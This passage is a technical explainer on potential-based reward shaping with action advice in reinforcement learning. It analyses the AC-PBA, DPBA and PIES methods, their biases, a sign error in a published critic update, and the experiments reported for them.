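which is positive if the step went better than expected. The actor uses δ in place of the return, so it can learn during the episode. The critic also corrects V(s) with δ, which is bootstrapping again.

One reason to use policy-gradient and actor-critic methods is that actions may be continuous, such as the force on a car. *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods*, a Harvard course text, points out that finding the best action then requires a computationally intensive search, even with good Q-values. The biased greedy rule would need the same search to maximize Q + Φ.

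A second reason is that the best policy may be random. If an agent cannot tell two places apart, and has to go right in one and up in the other, any fixed choice leaves it stuck in one of them. The biased greedy rule returns a single action, so it cannot supply the probabilities that a random policy needs. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) adds advice directly to a random policy by mixing the learned probabilities with an adviser's and taking the gradient through the mixture, whereas Xiao and colleagues kept the advice in the reward.

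### The bias and its correction

With look-ahead advice, the return from step t contains an extra −Φ(s_t,a_t), as before. At the fork, a potential of 1 on the good exit changes the returns to 0 for the good exit and 0.5 for the other. At p = 0.5, the corresponding updates are 0 and −0.25α, which average −0.125α, so the advice makes the good exit less probable on average even though it is correct.

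In general, the extra term subtracts the gradient of the policy's average potential from the true gradient, so the learner moves towards high return and away from recommended actions at the same time. Thomas and Brunskill (2017) explain the general reason in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so the updates due to a state-only baseline cancel when averaged over actions. They no longer cancel when the term varies with the action, because it weights them unequally.

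Xiao and colleagues correct the bias by adding Φ(s_t,a_t) back to the return. In REINFORCE, the corrected return equals the original return G_t at every step of every episode, so the advice has no effect on learning. They point this out and turn to actor-critic methods for that reason.

As with learners that use Q-values, the previous step's reward contains γΦ(s_t,a_t), which would offset −Φ(s_t,a_t). Policy-gradient programs normally leave out rewards received before the action whose probability they are adjusting. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its policy-gradient tutorial, proves that this is harmless when each past reward depends only on a state, an action and the next state, because such a reward is already fixed when the agent chooses a_t. Look-ahead advice does not meet this condition, because the advice for step t − 1 also depends on a_t.

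The size of the correction follows from the discounting. A reward one step in the past counts γ⁻¹ times as much as a reward now, so the dropped piece is worth

γ⁻¹ × γΦ(s_t,a_t) = Φ(s_t,a_t).

The rest of that earlier advice, −Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1}), does not depend on a_t and can stay out.

A version of REINFORCE that multiplies every update by the return of the whole episode would include the earlier rewards that offset the bias for later actions. The advice over the episode sums to −Φ(s₀,a₀), so only the first action would be biased. No earlier reward offsets that term, so the program would still have to add Φ(s₀,a₀) itself.

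REINFORCE can also be corrected without erasing the advice. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formula for a baseline that depends on the action, which subtracts the baseline from the return and then adds the gradient of the baseline's average over all actions. With Φ as the baseline, this restores the average of what the advice removed, instead of the exact amount for the action taken. At the fork with p = 0.5, the added term is 0.25α, so the two possible updates become +0.25α and 0. Their average is still 0.125α, but they are closer together than the original +0.5α and −0.25α.

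The potential then serves only to reduce variance. Tucker and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice. On two simulated robot tasks, learned baselines that depended on the action left about as much variance as baselines that depended only on the state.

### The algorithm, line by line

Xiao and colleagues call their algorithm AC-PBA. At each step the agent takes an action sampled from the actor and observes the reward and the next state. The algorithm sets the value of the next state to zero if the episode has ended and otherwise uses the critic's estimate. It then treats the two forms of advice differently.

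| | Look-ahead | Look-back |
|---|---|---|
| Error δ | r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s) | r + Φ(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair) + γV(s′) − V(s) |
| Signal to the actor | δ + Φ(s,a) | δ |
| Signal to the critic | δ | δ |

The actor changes θ by the product of its step size, its signal and ∇log π(a|s). For look-ahead advice, the signal is δ plus Φ(s,a), which cancels the Φ(s,a) term in δ. The critic uses δ without this addition because it learns the values of the advised rewards.

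The printed algorithm leaves some details to the programmer. The look-ahead error needs the next action, a′, but the loop does not sample it until the following pass, so the program should draw a′ before the update and then take that action. The algorithm also does not set the potentials to zero at the end of an episode or apply a final correction to look-back advice.

The last line, the critic's own update, appears to have the wrong sign. With ω for the critic's parameters, it reads

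ω ← ω − α δ ∇V(s).

A positive δ means that V(s) was too low, but this update lowers it further, so the sign should be plus. Suppose V(s) is 0, the step size is 0.1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 as the episode ends. The update moves the estimate to −0.1. The next error is then 1.1, which moves the estimate to −0.21, and it keeps falling. The mistake is easy to make because gradient descent on ½δ² starts with a minus sign, but δ contains −V(s), and this second minus sign cancels the first.

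The convergence proof in the same paper uses the plus sign. The 2022 extension, *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the minus sign in its algorithms. One of its theorems pairs the minus-sign update with a plus-sign equation for the critic's long-run behaviour, and its stability argument works only for the plus sign. The agents in both papers learned, so the code presumably used the plus sign.

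### What is left of look-ahead advice

After the correction, the actor's signal for look-ahead advice is

r + γΦ(s′,a′) + γV′(s′) − V′(s),

where V′ is the critic's estimate under the advised rewards. The potential of the action being judged has dropped out, and only the potential of the next action remains.

Suppose the critic has become accurate. Write Φ̄(s) for the average potential in s under the current policy. Look-ahead advice lowers each Q-value by Φ(s,a), so it lowers the value of the state by the average, and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ̄(s). Substituting this and averaging over the next action gives

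r + γV(s′) − V(s) + Φ̄(s).

The corrected signal is the unadvised signal plus a number that is the same for every action in s, so the average update is the same as without advice. At the fork with p = 0.5, V is 0.75 and V′ is 0.25. The corrected signals are 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 0.25 and −0.25 without advice, so the good exit's signal is 0.5 higher in both cases. Look-ahead advice can therefore guide the actor only while the critic is still wrong. After that, it adds noise, because a single sampled Φ(s′,a′) differs from its average.

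Even early in training, AC-PBA's look-ahead advice tells the actor only about states, although the designer wrote it about actions. Averaged over actions, the updates are the same as those for ordinary shaping with the state potential Φ̄(s), apart from a harmless state-only term in the actor's signal. At the fork, the potential on the good exit never affects the choice between exits, though it can draw the agent towards the fork.

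### What the theorems cover

Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper concerns the policies at which AC-PBA can settle. It has three assumptions:

- The critic is a weighted sum of known features, none of them redundant.
- The gradient ∇log π never exceeds some constant C in length.
- Both step sizes shrink at suitable rates, and the actor's shrinks faster, so that the critic in effect keeps up with the policy.

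Then at any limit point,

‖∇J‖ ≤ C × (critic error),

where J is the expected return in the original task, without advice. The critic error is the root-mean-square difference between the critic's estimates and the true values of the states under the advised rewards, over the states that the policy visits.

If the critic can represent those values exactly, the gradient is zero at the limit, so no small change to the policy would improve the return to first order, though the policy may not be optimal. Tucker and colleagues note that one-step actor-critic updates are biased whenever the critic is inexact, with or without advice. A bound in terms of critic error is therefore about the best one could expect.

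The look-ahead correction has an analogue for look-back advice, which adds the average deduction, γ⁻¹E[Φ(previous pair) | s], to the actor's signal. Proposition 3 shows that this addition makes no difference on average if learning is on-policy and the policy depends only on the current state. The averaging argument and its conditions are the same as in 2003. Xiao and colleagues conclude that look-back advice needs no correction.

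The proposition compares two versions of the update but does not show that either follows the gradient of the original task. That claim rests on Theorem 1, which is proved only for look-ahead advice, with the remark that the look-back case "follows similarly". The look-back case does not follow similarly, because the proof replaces the return after an action with the immediate reward plus the critic's value of the next state. With look-back advice, the next reward includes a deduction for the action just taken, and a critic that takes only the state as input can account for that deduction only on average.

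The hall from the discussion of look-back advice gives a counterexample if the reward for a₂ is 1 instead of 0.5. As before, a₁ has reward 0 and potential 1, and a₂ has potential 0. Let p be the probability of a₁. The average deduction in the hall is p/γ, so an accurate critic values the hall at −p/γ. Before subtracting the start state's value, the actor's signals are

a₁: 0 + 1 − γ × p/γ = 1 − p,

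a₂: 1 + 0 − γ × p/γ = 1 − p.

The start state's advised value is also 1 − p, so both signals are zero and the actor stops learning at whatever p it has reached, even though a₂ is better by 1. The critic's estimates are correct averages for both states, so the bound in Theorem 1 implies a zero gradient, but the gradient is not zero. With the original reward of 0.5 for a₂, the actor would move towards a₁, the worse action.

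The bound would hold if the hall's value were defined separately for each way of arriving, but the critic error would then never vanish, so the theorem would guarantee little. Giving the critic the previous pair's potential as an extra input would remove the underlying problem, as it did for Sarsa.

### Two experiments

On two tasks, Xiao and colleagues compared four learners: an actor-critic without advice, the same actor-critic with a state potential, and AC-PBA with each of the two forms of advice.

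The first task was a 10 × 10 grid with a puddle across one row. The agent could cross the puddle only by jumping, which succeeded with probability 0.2 in the main test. Each action earned a reward of −0.05, and reaching the goal earned 1,000. The action potential was large for moves that brought the agent closer to the goal. Its average over the five actions in each state equalled the state potential used for comparison.

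With look-back advice, the agent learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. The state potential helped slightly. With look-ahead advice, the agent learned faster at first than with the state potential, but then slowed down and needed about as many episodes as without advice. When Xiao and colleagues varied the chance of a successful jump, look-back advice also gave the highest reward over the first 100 episodes on the harder versions.

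The grid does not really test whether advice works when the best policy has to be random. They made the two cells next to the goal look identical to the agent and inferred that any optimal policy must be random. That would follow if the agent had to do well from both cells, but it always starts in the opposite corner, so a fixed policy can approach the goal through the same cell every time.

The second task was mountain car with continuous force. Each step carried a penalty equal to the square of the force, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 100, so an agent that had not yet found the goal could do well by sitting still. The action potential was again 1 for following the hint about the direction of motion and 0 otherwise. The state potential was the car's position plus 2. Each learner had ten trials with different random seeds.

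| Learner | Trials that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| No advice | 10% |
| State potential | 20% |
| Look-ahead advice | 40% |
| Look-back advice | 100% |

In the other trials, the car ended up stationary at the bottom of the valley. The state potential penalises the run-up the car needs on the opposite slope.

With only ten trials, the evidence that look-ahead advice helped at all is weak. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as large as that between one success and four would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two learners were equally good. The figure for the gap between four successes and ten is about 1%, so the advantage of look-back advice over look-ahead is fairly solid.

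### Why did look-back advice do so well?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that look-back advice does better because it doesn't require estimating the next action. They say a poor next action on the grid could make a good move look bad. This agrees with the derivation above, in which the sampled Φ(s′,a′) is a source of noise. The derivation also suggests why look-ahead advice did little for the grid agent in the end. If the agent starts by choosing at random, the matched averages make its expected updates the same as those for the state potential.

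Another possible explanation is that look-back advice worked partly because its bonuses did not cancel. Nobody has tested this, but it is plausible. The critic in both tasks takes only the state as input, so a recommended action can keep part of its bonus, as in the hall. Because the advice was good, a lasting bonus would help.

The step sizes used on the grid make this more likely. The actor's was 0.2 and the critic's was 0.001, the reverse of the order Theorem 1 requires. If the critic stores one value per state, a hundred visits to a state move its estimate only about a tenth of the way to a fixed target. Until the critic catches up, the actor receives Φ(s,a) as a bonus for each recommended move with almost nothing to offset it, and the later deduction applies to a different decision.

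In mountain car, one push changes the position and speed only a little, so a neural-network critic will probably give nearly the same value to the state after a push with the motion as to the state after a push against it. The push with the motion then keeps most of its bonus of 1. The other learners failed by sitting still. The bonus would make that unattractive, because a gentle push incurs only a very small penalty.

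Tucker and colleagues had earlier found something similar in methods meant to speed up learning by reducing variance without adding bias. They reported that the released code departed from the published formulas in small ways that added bias, and that these departures were crucial to the gains.

Two experiments would test this hypothesis. The first gives the critic the previous potential as an input, which restores the cancellation. If the advantage of look-back advice then shrinks, the leftover bonus accounted for part of it. The second reverses the advice, which would expose a lasting bonus for the wrong actions.

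The 2022 extension includes neither test. It covers single agents and teams, but its single-agent experiments use the same two tasks and report the same figures as the original paper, so they are not an independent replication. The extension also drops look-ahead advice to avoid estimating a future action.

The extension restates Proposition 3 and derives the 2019 single-agent bound as a corollary of a multi-agent theorem. That theorem adds assumptions, including bounded rewards and a projection that keeps the policy's parameters within a fixed region. Its bound multiplies the critic error by 1 + γ because it counts the error at the current state as well as at the next one. The extra 1 is unnecessary because an error at the current state is the same for every action there, so it averages out like any baseline. The step that transfers the result to the original task again uses the look-ahead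 identity, so the proof does not cover look-back advice, which is the only form of action advice in the single-agent experiments.

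## Learning a potential from arbitrary advice: the 2015 method and its flaw

In the methods described so far, the designer writes the potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that an expert may know which actions deserve a reward without knowing which potential would produce it. In their example, the expert recommends the same action in two neighbouring states. The potentials in those states can cancel, and the expert may not know that the states are neighbours. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), was meant to let the expert specify the reward directly, for example 0.1 for pushing the cart the way the pole leans. A program would then find a potential whose look-ahead advice gives about that much reward.

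### Turning an advice reward into a potential

Write R†(s,a) for the expert's advice reward. The program needs a potential for which

γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a).

Moving the terms around gives

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′).

Q-values satisfy the same equation on average, with the task's reward in place of −R†. An agent can therefore learn Φ in the way it learns Q, by treating the negated advice as a reward. DPBA keeps a second table for this purpose and does the following at each step of training:

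1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives the task reward r and the advice reward R†, arrives in s′ and chooses its next action a′.
2. The program updates the potential: Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[−R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)], where β is a step size.
3. It computes the shaping reward F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′,a′) − Φₜ(s,a), with the new table in the first term and the old one in the second.
4. Sarsa updates Q(s,a) with r + F as the reward.

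Suppose γ = 0.9 and an episode consists of two moves, each with an advice reward of 1. Once Φ has converged, the last move has potential −1 and the first has −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1 for the first move and 0 + 1 = 1 for the last, which matches the expert's advice. Recommended actions end up with low potentials, whereas a designer using ordinary look-ahead advice would give them high ones.

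If the next state or action is random, a single shaping reward can differ from R†. The difference is γ times the gap between the next pair's potential and the expected value of that potential, so it is zero on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe this difference as encouraging transitions that turn out better than expected. Since Φ is learned from negated advice, "better" means less advice reward lies ahead.

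The potential Φ depends on the agent's policy, which changes as Q changes. To let Φ keep up, the method requires Q's step size α to shrink faster than Φ's step size β, so that α/β goes to zero.

### Why a zero start seemed safe

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) had already proved, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, that a state potential may change while the agent learns, provided each shaping reward uses the potentials that its two states had when the agent visited them. The potential does not have to converge, and their experiments included random potentials that never did.

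Harutyunyan and colleagues extended this argument to state-action pairs. They added up the shaping rewards along a path, cancelled the terms in the middle, and concluded that advice changes the Q-values by

−Φ₀(s,a),

where Φ₀ is the potential table at the start of training. The biased greedy rule would then need to add back only Φ₀. If the table starts at zero there is nothing to add, so the plain greedy rule would be safe. DPBA would thus accept any advice reward, preserve the optimal policies and leave the agent's action rule alone.

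### The 2015 experiments

The first test was a version of the bicycle problem on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and receives a positive reward only at the goal in the bottom right corner. An episode also ends after 10,000 steps. The expert gives 1 for every move right or down. Three Sarsa agents learned for 100 episodes in each of 50 runs, with γ = 0.99 and a random action one time in ten.

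The agent that received the advice directly, as an extra reward with no potential, got worse over time because it found a way to collect advice rewards without finishing. The DPBA agent reached the goal and learned much faster than the agent without advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues took this as evidence that DPBA behaves like true potential-based shaping.

The second test was the cart-pole task, where the performance of one learner with a fixed action potential had collapsed at a low discount factor γ. The table gives the average number of steps, out of a possible 10,000, for which each of the other learners kept the pole up at its best γ.

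| Learner | γ | Last tenth of training | All of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.8 | 5,114.7 | 3,121.8 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 9,511.0 | 6,820.6 |
| State potential from the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860.0 | 8,292.3 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,982.4 | 9,180.5 |

DPBA also led when every learner used γ = 0.8, with 8,662.2 steps in the last tenth of training against 6,357.1 for direct addition.

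These scores are good evidence of fast learning, but cart-pole cannot test whether DPBA preserves the optimal policies. As Harutyunyan and colleagues note, an endless cycle of rewarded pushes is useful in this task because the aim is to keep the episode going. The low discount factor also made the task's own reward less important. If the penalty for a fall is again 1, a fall three steps away counts for 0.4³ = 0.064, less than a single advice reward of 0.1. An agent that mostly followed the hint would do well here whether or not the method was policy invariant.

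### The wrong index

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, published the refutation five years later. They wanted a method that accepts arbitrary advice, leaves the optimal policy unchanged and speeds up learning when the advice is good. They repeated the 2015 grid experiment and ran a similar cart-pole test, with episodes of at most 200 steps and a reward of 1 per step. DPBA again learned faster than plain Sarsa, but it failed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, a requirement the 2015 experiments had not tested.

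The mistake is in the subscript of Φ₀. Suppose the agent visits the pair (s,a) at step t of training. Discounted to that step, the shaping rewards that follow are

γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(s,a),

γ²Φₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂,aₜ₊₂) − γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁),

and so on. Every potential after the first appears twice, with the same time index and opposite signs. If the potential of terminal states is zero, the sum is

−Φₜ(s,a).

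The 2015 derivation numbers the steps of the return from 0, so the leftover term appears as Φ₀(s,a). The subscript 0 refers to the step at which the return begins, but Harutyunyan and colleagues read it as the start of training. The two are the same only for the first state-action pair the agent visits. For every later visit, the bias is the current potential, which moves away from zero as soon as the program starts learning from the advice.

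In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko correctly wrote the leftover term as Φ(s,t), where t is the current time. The same paper also uses t₀ for the first step of a sequence in one proof and for the time before learning in another, so the two meanings were easy to confuse. The confusion is harmless with a state potential, because at any given time the leftover term is the same for every action.

### DPBA as direct reward addition

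Unless a source is named, the calculations in the rest of this section are worked out from the definitions and the published settings, not taken from the papers.

Let A^π(s,a) be the discounted sum of advice rewards the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows π. Once the potential has settled for this policy, it equals −A^π(s,a), because the program learned it from the negated advice. Subtracting the potential from the task's Q-value gives

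Q′^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) + A^π(s,a).

An agent that received r + R† directly would have the same values. So once the potential has settled, DPBA is equivalent in expectation to adding the advice directly to the reward, which it was meant to avoid. If both tables settle and the agent uses the plain greedy rule, it follows a policy that is optimal for the task reward plus the advice but may not be optimal for the task.

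The fork shows the change from one regime to the other. The good exit is worth 1 and the poor exit 0.5, and the expert wrongly gives an advice reward of 1 for the poor exit. Either exit ends the episode, so the shaping reward is minus the current potential. With β = 0.5, successive tries of the poor exit go as follows:

| Try | Potential before the try | Shaping reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
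| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | −0.875 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| Limit | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The 2015 claim is correct on the first try, when the advice adds nothing to the value. From the third try onwards, the poor exit yields more reward than the good one, so an agent that keeps trying both will come to prefer the poor exit.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that the shaping reward equals R† on average once Φ has settled. This result and the 1999 theorem together could have exposed the flaw. According to the second half of that theorem, an added reward that is not a difference of state potentials may make a suboptimal policy look best. Q-values depend only on average rewards, so a shaping reward that averages R† carries the same risk as R†. Therefore, no method can reproduce arbitrary advice rewards on average and also guarantee that the plain greedy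 rule finds an optimal policy.

The equivalence applies to the values at the end of learning. Before then, the two learners can behave very differently, as their cart-pole scores at γ = 0.8 suggest. The difference was even larger on the 2015 grid.

### Why the agent on the large grid did not loop

When the advice reward is added directly, an agent in the 20 × 20 grid gets a higher return by never finishing. The shortest route takes 38 moves, each with an advice reward of 1. At γ = 0.99 these rewards are worth about 32 at the start, and the goal adds less than 1 if its reward is 1, as in the 2020 replication. Stepping right and left between two cells forever earns an advice reward on every second move, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Pushing right against the right-hand wall forever is worth 100, if the push leaves the agent where it is and still counts as a move right. A DPBA agent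 with a settled potential would have the same preferences, so it should have looped too.

It probably did not loop because its potential was still far from settled. The experiment used β = 0.1. If neighbouring recommended moves have about equal potentials, n updates of each bring them to roughly

−100 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The potential of a state-action pair that the agent visits once in each of the 100 episodes reaches about −9.5. The shaping reward for one recommended move followed by another is then only about 0.01 × 9.5, or a tenth of what the expert specified.

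While the potential is falling, a loop can even bring the agent a negative shaping reward. For example, the first push against the wall lowers the pair's potential from 0 to −0.1, so the shaping reward is 0.99 × (−0.1) − 0 = −0.099. An agent that receives the advice directly gets +1 for the same push and will tend to repeat it, whereas the DPBA agent, if its estimates started at zero, already prefers another action. Repeated pushes bring it a negative shaping reward until the potential has fallen to about −9, which takes some 95 pushes.

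The same thing happens in longer loops. If γ were 1, the shaping rewards for a loop that returns to the same pair would add up to the change in that pair's potential since the last visit, which is negative while the potential is falling. With γ = 0.99, the agent also gains about one hundredth of the potential's size at each step, so the total is positive only when these gains exceed the fall.

Meanwhile, the advice can still guide the agent. Each update of a recommended move subtracts an extra 0.1 from its potential, and the return from a state-action pair includes the negative of its potential. Moves right and down therefore look better early on, before going round in circles becomes worthwhile. DPBA worked well in the experiment, where the advice was good and the run was short.

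The 2015 theory requires step sizes that let Φ settle before Q does, so that the shaping reward matches the advice. If the experiment had run long enough for that to happen, the agent should have started to loop. A longer run, with a step size for Q that does not shrink too early, would test this explanation.

### Bad advice on a 2 × 2 grid

Behboudian and colleagues tested policy invariance directly on a grid with four cells. Reaching the goal earns 1, every other move earns 0, and an episode ends after 100 steps if the agent has not reached the goal. A bad expert gives an advice reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. The researchers used Sarsa with γ = 0.3, started both tables at zero and averaged the results over 50 runs.

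Plain Sarsa found the shortest route, but DPBA did not converge to it. To check whether the agent had stopped exploring too soon, the experiment was repeated with the initial rate of random actions raised from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5. DPBA still did not find the optimal policy.

The numbers explain why exploration was no help. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, the journal version of the work, list the moves that a good expert recommends: right from cell 1, up from cell 2 and left from cell 3. This implies a route of three moves, with cell 1 as the start. From cell 2, the agent can reach the goal in two moves, which is worth 0.3 at γ = 0.3. Alternatively it can step back to cell 1 for an advice reward of 1, return to cell 2 for nothing, and repeat. That is worth

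1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.10.

Under task reward plus advice, going back and forth from cell 1 is therefore worth 0.33, while going to the goal is worth 0.09. An agent whose potential has settled would shuttle between the first two cells, and more exploration would only make its estimates of these values more accurate.

The low discount factor also makes this a clearer test than the large grid. The potentials have to fall only to about −1.1 or −1.3, depending on the advice, whereas on the large grid they had to fall most of the way to −50 or −100. With β = 0.5, the value in the best-performing DPBA setting, they can settle within a few dozen updates.

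At a high discount factor, even the good expert's advice would make looping on the small grid more rewarding than finishing. Suppose the agent is in cell 3, next to the goal. Finishing earns 1 from the task and 1 from the expert, a total of 2. If the agent instead repeatedly steps back to cell 2 for no reward and returns to cell 3 for an advice reward of 1, its discounted return is γ/(1 − γ²). This exceeds 2 once γ is above about 0.78. At the experiment's γ of 0.3, it is only 0.33, so the good advice was safe.

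### The corrected rule and its cost

Once the bias is known to be Φₜ, the repair follows from the 2003 paper. The agent should choose the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + Φₜ(s,a),

which is the biased greedy rule with the current potential. Behboudian and colleagues call the result corrected DPBA. With the bad expert on the 2 × 2 grid, it converged to the optimal policy.

With the good expert, corrected DPBA again found the optimal policy, but surprisingly it learned more slowly than Sarsa without advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between old and current potentials. The learned Q-value contains shaping rewards from earlier visits, when the potential was closer to zero, but the action rule adds the latest, more negative potential. For the actions the expert recommends, the rule therefore subtracts more than the shaping rewards added. In their simulation, the potential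 of moving right from cell 1 was −0.09 after 10 episodes, −0.56 after 30 and −0.92 after 50. It began to level off only then, at about the same time as the agent began to find the optimal policy.

The effect can be written exactly. Let S(s,a) be the score Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a) that the corrected agent uses to choose actions. Its Sarsa error is

r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) = r + γS(s′,a′) − S(s,a),

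which is the error of an unadvised learner with S as its table. (This assumes that the next pair is not the same pair again.) But the score also moves when the potential does, so the full update is

S(s,a) ← S(s,a) + α[r + γS(s′,a′) − S(s,a)] + the change in Φ(s,a).

For a fixed potential the last term is zero, and the formula reduces to the 2003 result that look-ahead advice is equivalent to a starting guess. Devlin and Kudenko had shown for state potentials that this equivalence ends when the potential changes during training, because a starting guess cannot include later changes. In corrected DPBA the starting guess is zero for every action, so the agent gets no initial help. The potential of a recommended action then falls during training, and each drop lowers that action's score, so the agent in effect receives the advice gradually and with the wrong sign.

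For example, suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the expert correctly gives it an advice reward of 1. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the best settings for the good expert, the score rises to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 over the first three tries. Without advice and with the same α, the learned value would be 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488. After ten tries, the score is 0.65 with advice and the learned value is 0.89 without it. Both converge to 1, because the instalments stop once the potential has settled.

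With a bad expert, the same instalments lower the scores of the wrong actions, so they should help. The tuned step sizes on the 2 × 2 grid fit this account, since the best β was half of α when the advice was good and four times α when it was bad. On the large grid, again with good advice, the best β was a tenth of α, which nearly switches the advice off. The cart-pole result does not fit, because the best β there was five times α.

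The update formula suggests that much of the slowdown with good advice comes from the minus sign in DPBA. Harutyunyan and colleagues needed the minus sign to make the shaping reward match the advice, but the corrected rule does not need that match. If the program learned Φ from R† instead of −R†, the instalments would raise the score of a recommended action and would still stop when the potential settled. Behboudian and colleagues did not test this version. They kept the 2015 sign in corrected DPBA, and in PIES, their alternative, they removed the advice from the reward.

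## Putting advice in the action rule instead of the reward

PIES, short for policy invariant explicit shaping, accepts the same arbitrary advice rewards as DPBA but leaves the task's reward alone. The agent keeps two tables. It learns Q from the task reward, exactly as an unadvised Sarsa agent would, and learns Φ separately from the advice. It combines them only when it picks an action, choosing the one with the highest

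Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

The weight ξ starts at 1, falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero, and then stays there. A larger C therefore keeps the advice in use for longer. Unless a source is named, the numerical examples and calculations in this section were worked out from these definitions and the published settings, not taken from a paper.

The minus sign comes from DPBA, whose convention Behboudian and colleagues kept. Φ adds up negated advice rewards, so a recommended action has a negative Φ, and subtracting it raises the action's score. They note that learning Φ from the advice itself and adding it would work equally well. The pseudocode in their 2021 journal version does this, but the surrounding text keeps the minus sign. Combining the update from one with the action rule from the other would steer the agent away from the actions the expert recommends.

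The published schedule subtracts 1/C from ξ whenever ξ is not exactly zero. With C = 10, ordinary computer arithmetic leaves about 10⁻¹⁶ after subtracting 0.1 from 1 ten times. A program that followed the schedule literally would then continue to −0.1, −0.2 and below, and the advice would return with the wrong sign. Setting ξ to zero whenever the subtraction would make it negative prevents this.

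### One decision as the advice fades

At the fork, the good exit is worth 1 and the poor exit 0.5. Suppose the expert wrongly gives an advice reward of 1 for the poor exit. Once both learned tables have converged, Φ is −1 for the poor exit and 0 for the good one. The table compares PIES with look-ahead advice with a potential of 1 on the poor exit.

| Method | Learned Q, good | Learned Q, poor | Score, good | Score, poor | Choice |
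|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIES, ξ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | poor |
| PIES, ξ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | good |
| PIES, ξ = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | good |
| Look-ahead advice, biased greedy rule | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | good |

Both methods combine Q and Φ in the action rule, but for different reasons. The biased greedy rule corrects a bias in the learned values, so the agent must keep adding the potential for as long as it uses those values. Fading the potential out would leave the plain greedy rule, with its bias against recommended actions. In PIES, the learned Q-values contain no advice and need no such correction. The added term is a temporary preference, and the agent would keep taking the poor exit if the term stayed at full strength.

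The two exits tie at ξ = 0.5. With C = 5 the agent gets past that point in the fourth episode, and with C = 50 in the twenty-seventh. In general, the agent follows wrong advice as long as ξ times the amount by which the advice favours the wrong action exceeds the action gap. So although ξ fades linearly, the agent's choice can change abruptly. On the grid, the action gap 20 moves from the goal was about 0.016. Suppose wrong advice favours the wrong step there by 1. With C = 100, ξ is still 0.02 in episode 99, so the agent follows the bad advice at that distance until the hundredth episode.

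### What the guarantee still requires

Once ξ reaches zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, even though it followed advice earlier. Sarsa's usual convergence result then applies if its conditions hold. One condition is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which fading the advice does not ensure.

Suppose the agent at the fork starts with Q = 0 for both exits and never explores. Under the bad advice, it soon takes the poor exit every time, and its estimate for that exit approaches 0.5. When the advice is gone, the agent still takes the poor exit because its estimate for the good exit is still 0. In the 2 × 2 grid experiments, the rate of random actions also fell from 0.1 to zero, so a designer who copies this has to make sure that the agent keeps exploring after the advice is gone.

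The agent also needs training time after the advice has faded out. Until then, Sarsa learns the values of a policy that includes the advice. Once the agent switches to the good exit at the fork, it has to relearn the value of "go" in the start state and the values of any earlier actions. This will take a very long time if the step sizes have become tiny by then.

### The published experiments

The first test used the 2 × 2 grid on which DPBA had failed when given bad advice. PIES found the shortest route with the bad expert. With the good expert, it learned only slightly faster than plain Sarsa, because plain Sarsa solves such a small task within a few episodes.

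Behboudian and colleagues tried C values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 and reported the best value for each expert: 5 for the bad one and 50 for the good one. A user would have to know the quality of the advice to choose C this way, and a user who knew the advice was bad would not give it to the agent.

The 2021 version weakens this objection. With good advice, Behboudian and colleagues found that the choice of C made almost no difference on the small grid. With bad advice and C = 50, the agent still reached the optimal policy soon after the advice had faded, so a wrong choice led to only about C episodes of poor behaviour. On a real robot, or in a task where an episode takes hours, that could still be too many.

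The larger tasks came with good advice only. The table gives the settings with the best overall learning curves.

| Task | Runs | C values tried | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 grid | 50 | 50 to 300 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | 30 | 50 to 300 | 200 |
| Mountain car | 20 | 200 to 500 | 500 |

In all three, PIES learned faster than both plain Sarsa and corrected DPBA. The 2021 version added mountain car, with a reward of −1 per step and at most 10,000 steps per episode. The best C for mountain car was the largest one tried, so a slower fade might have done better. None of these agents received bad advice, so the evidence that PIES recovers from it is limited to the argument above and a grid with four cells. These agents used tables or linear approximators; Forbes and colleagues later tried PIES on the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

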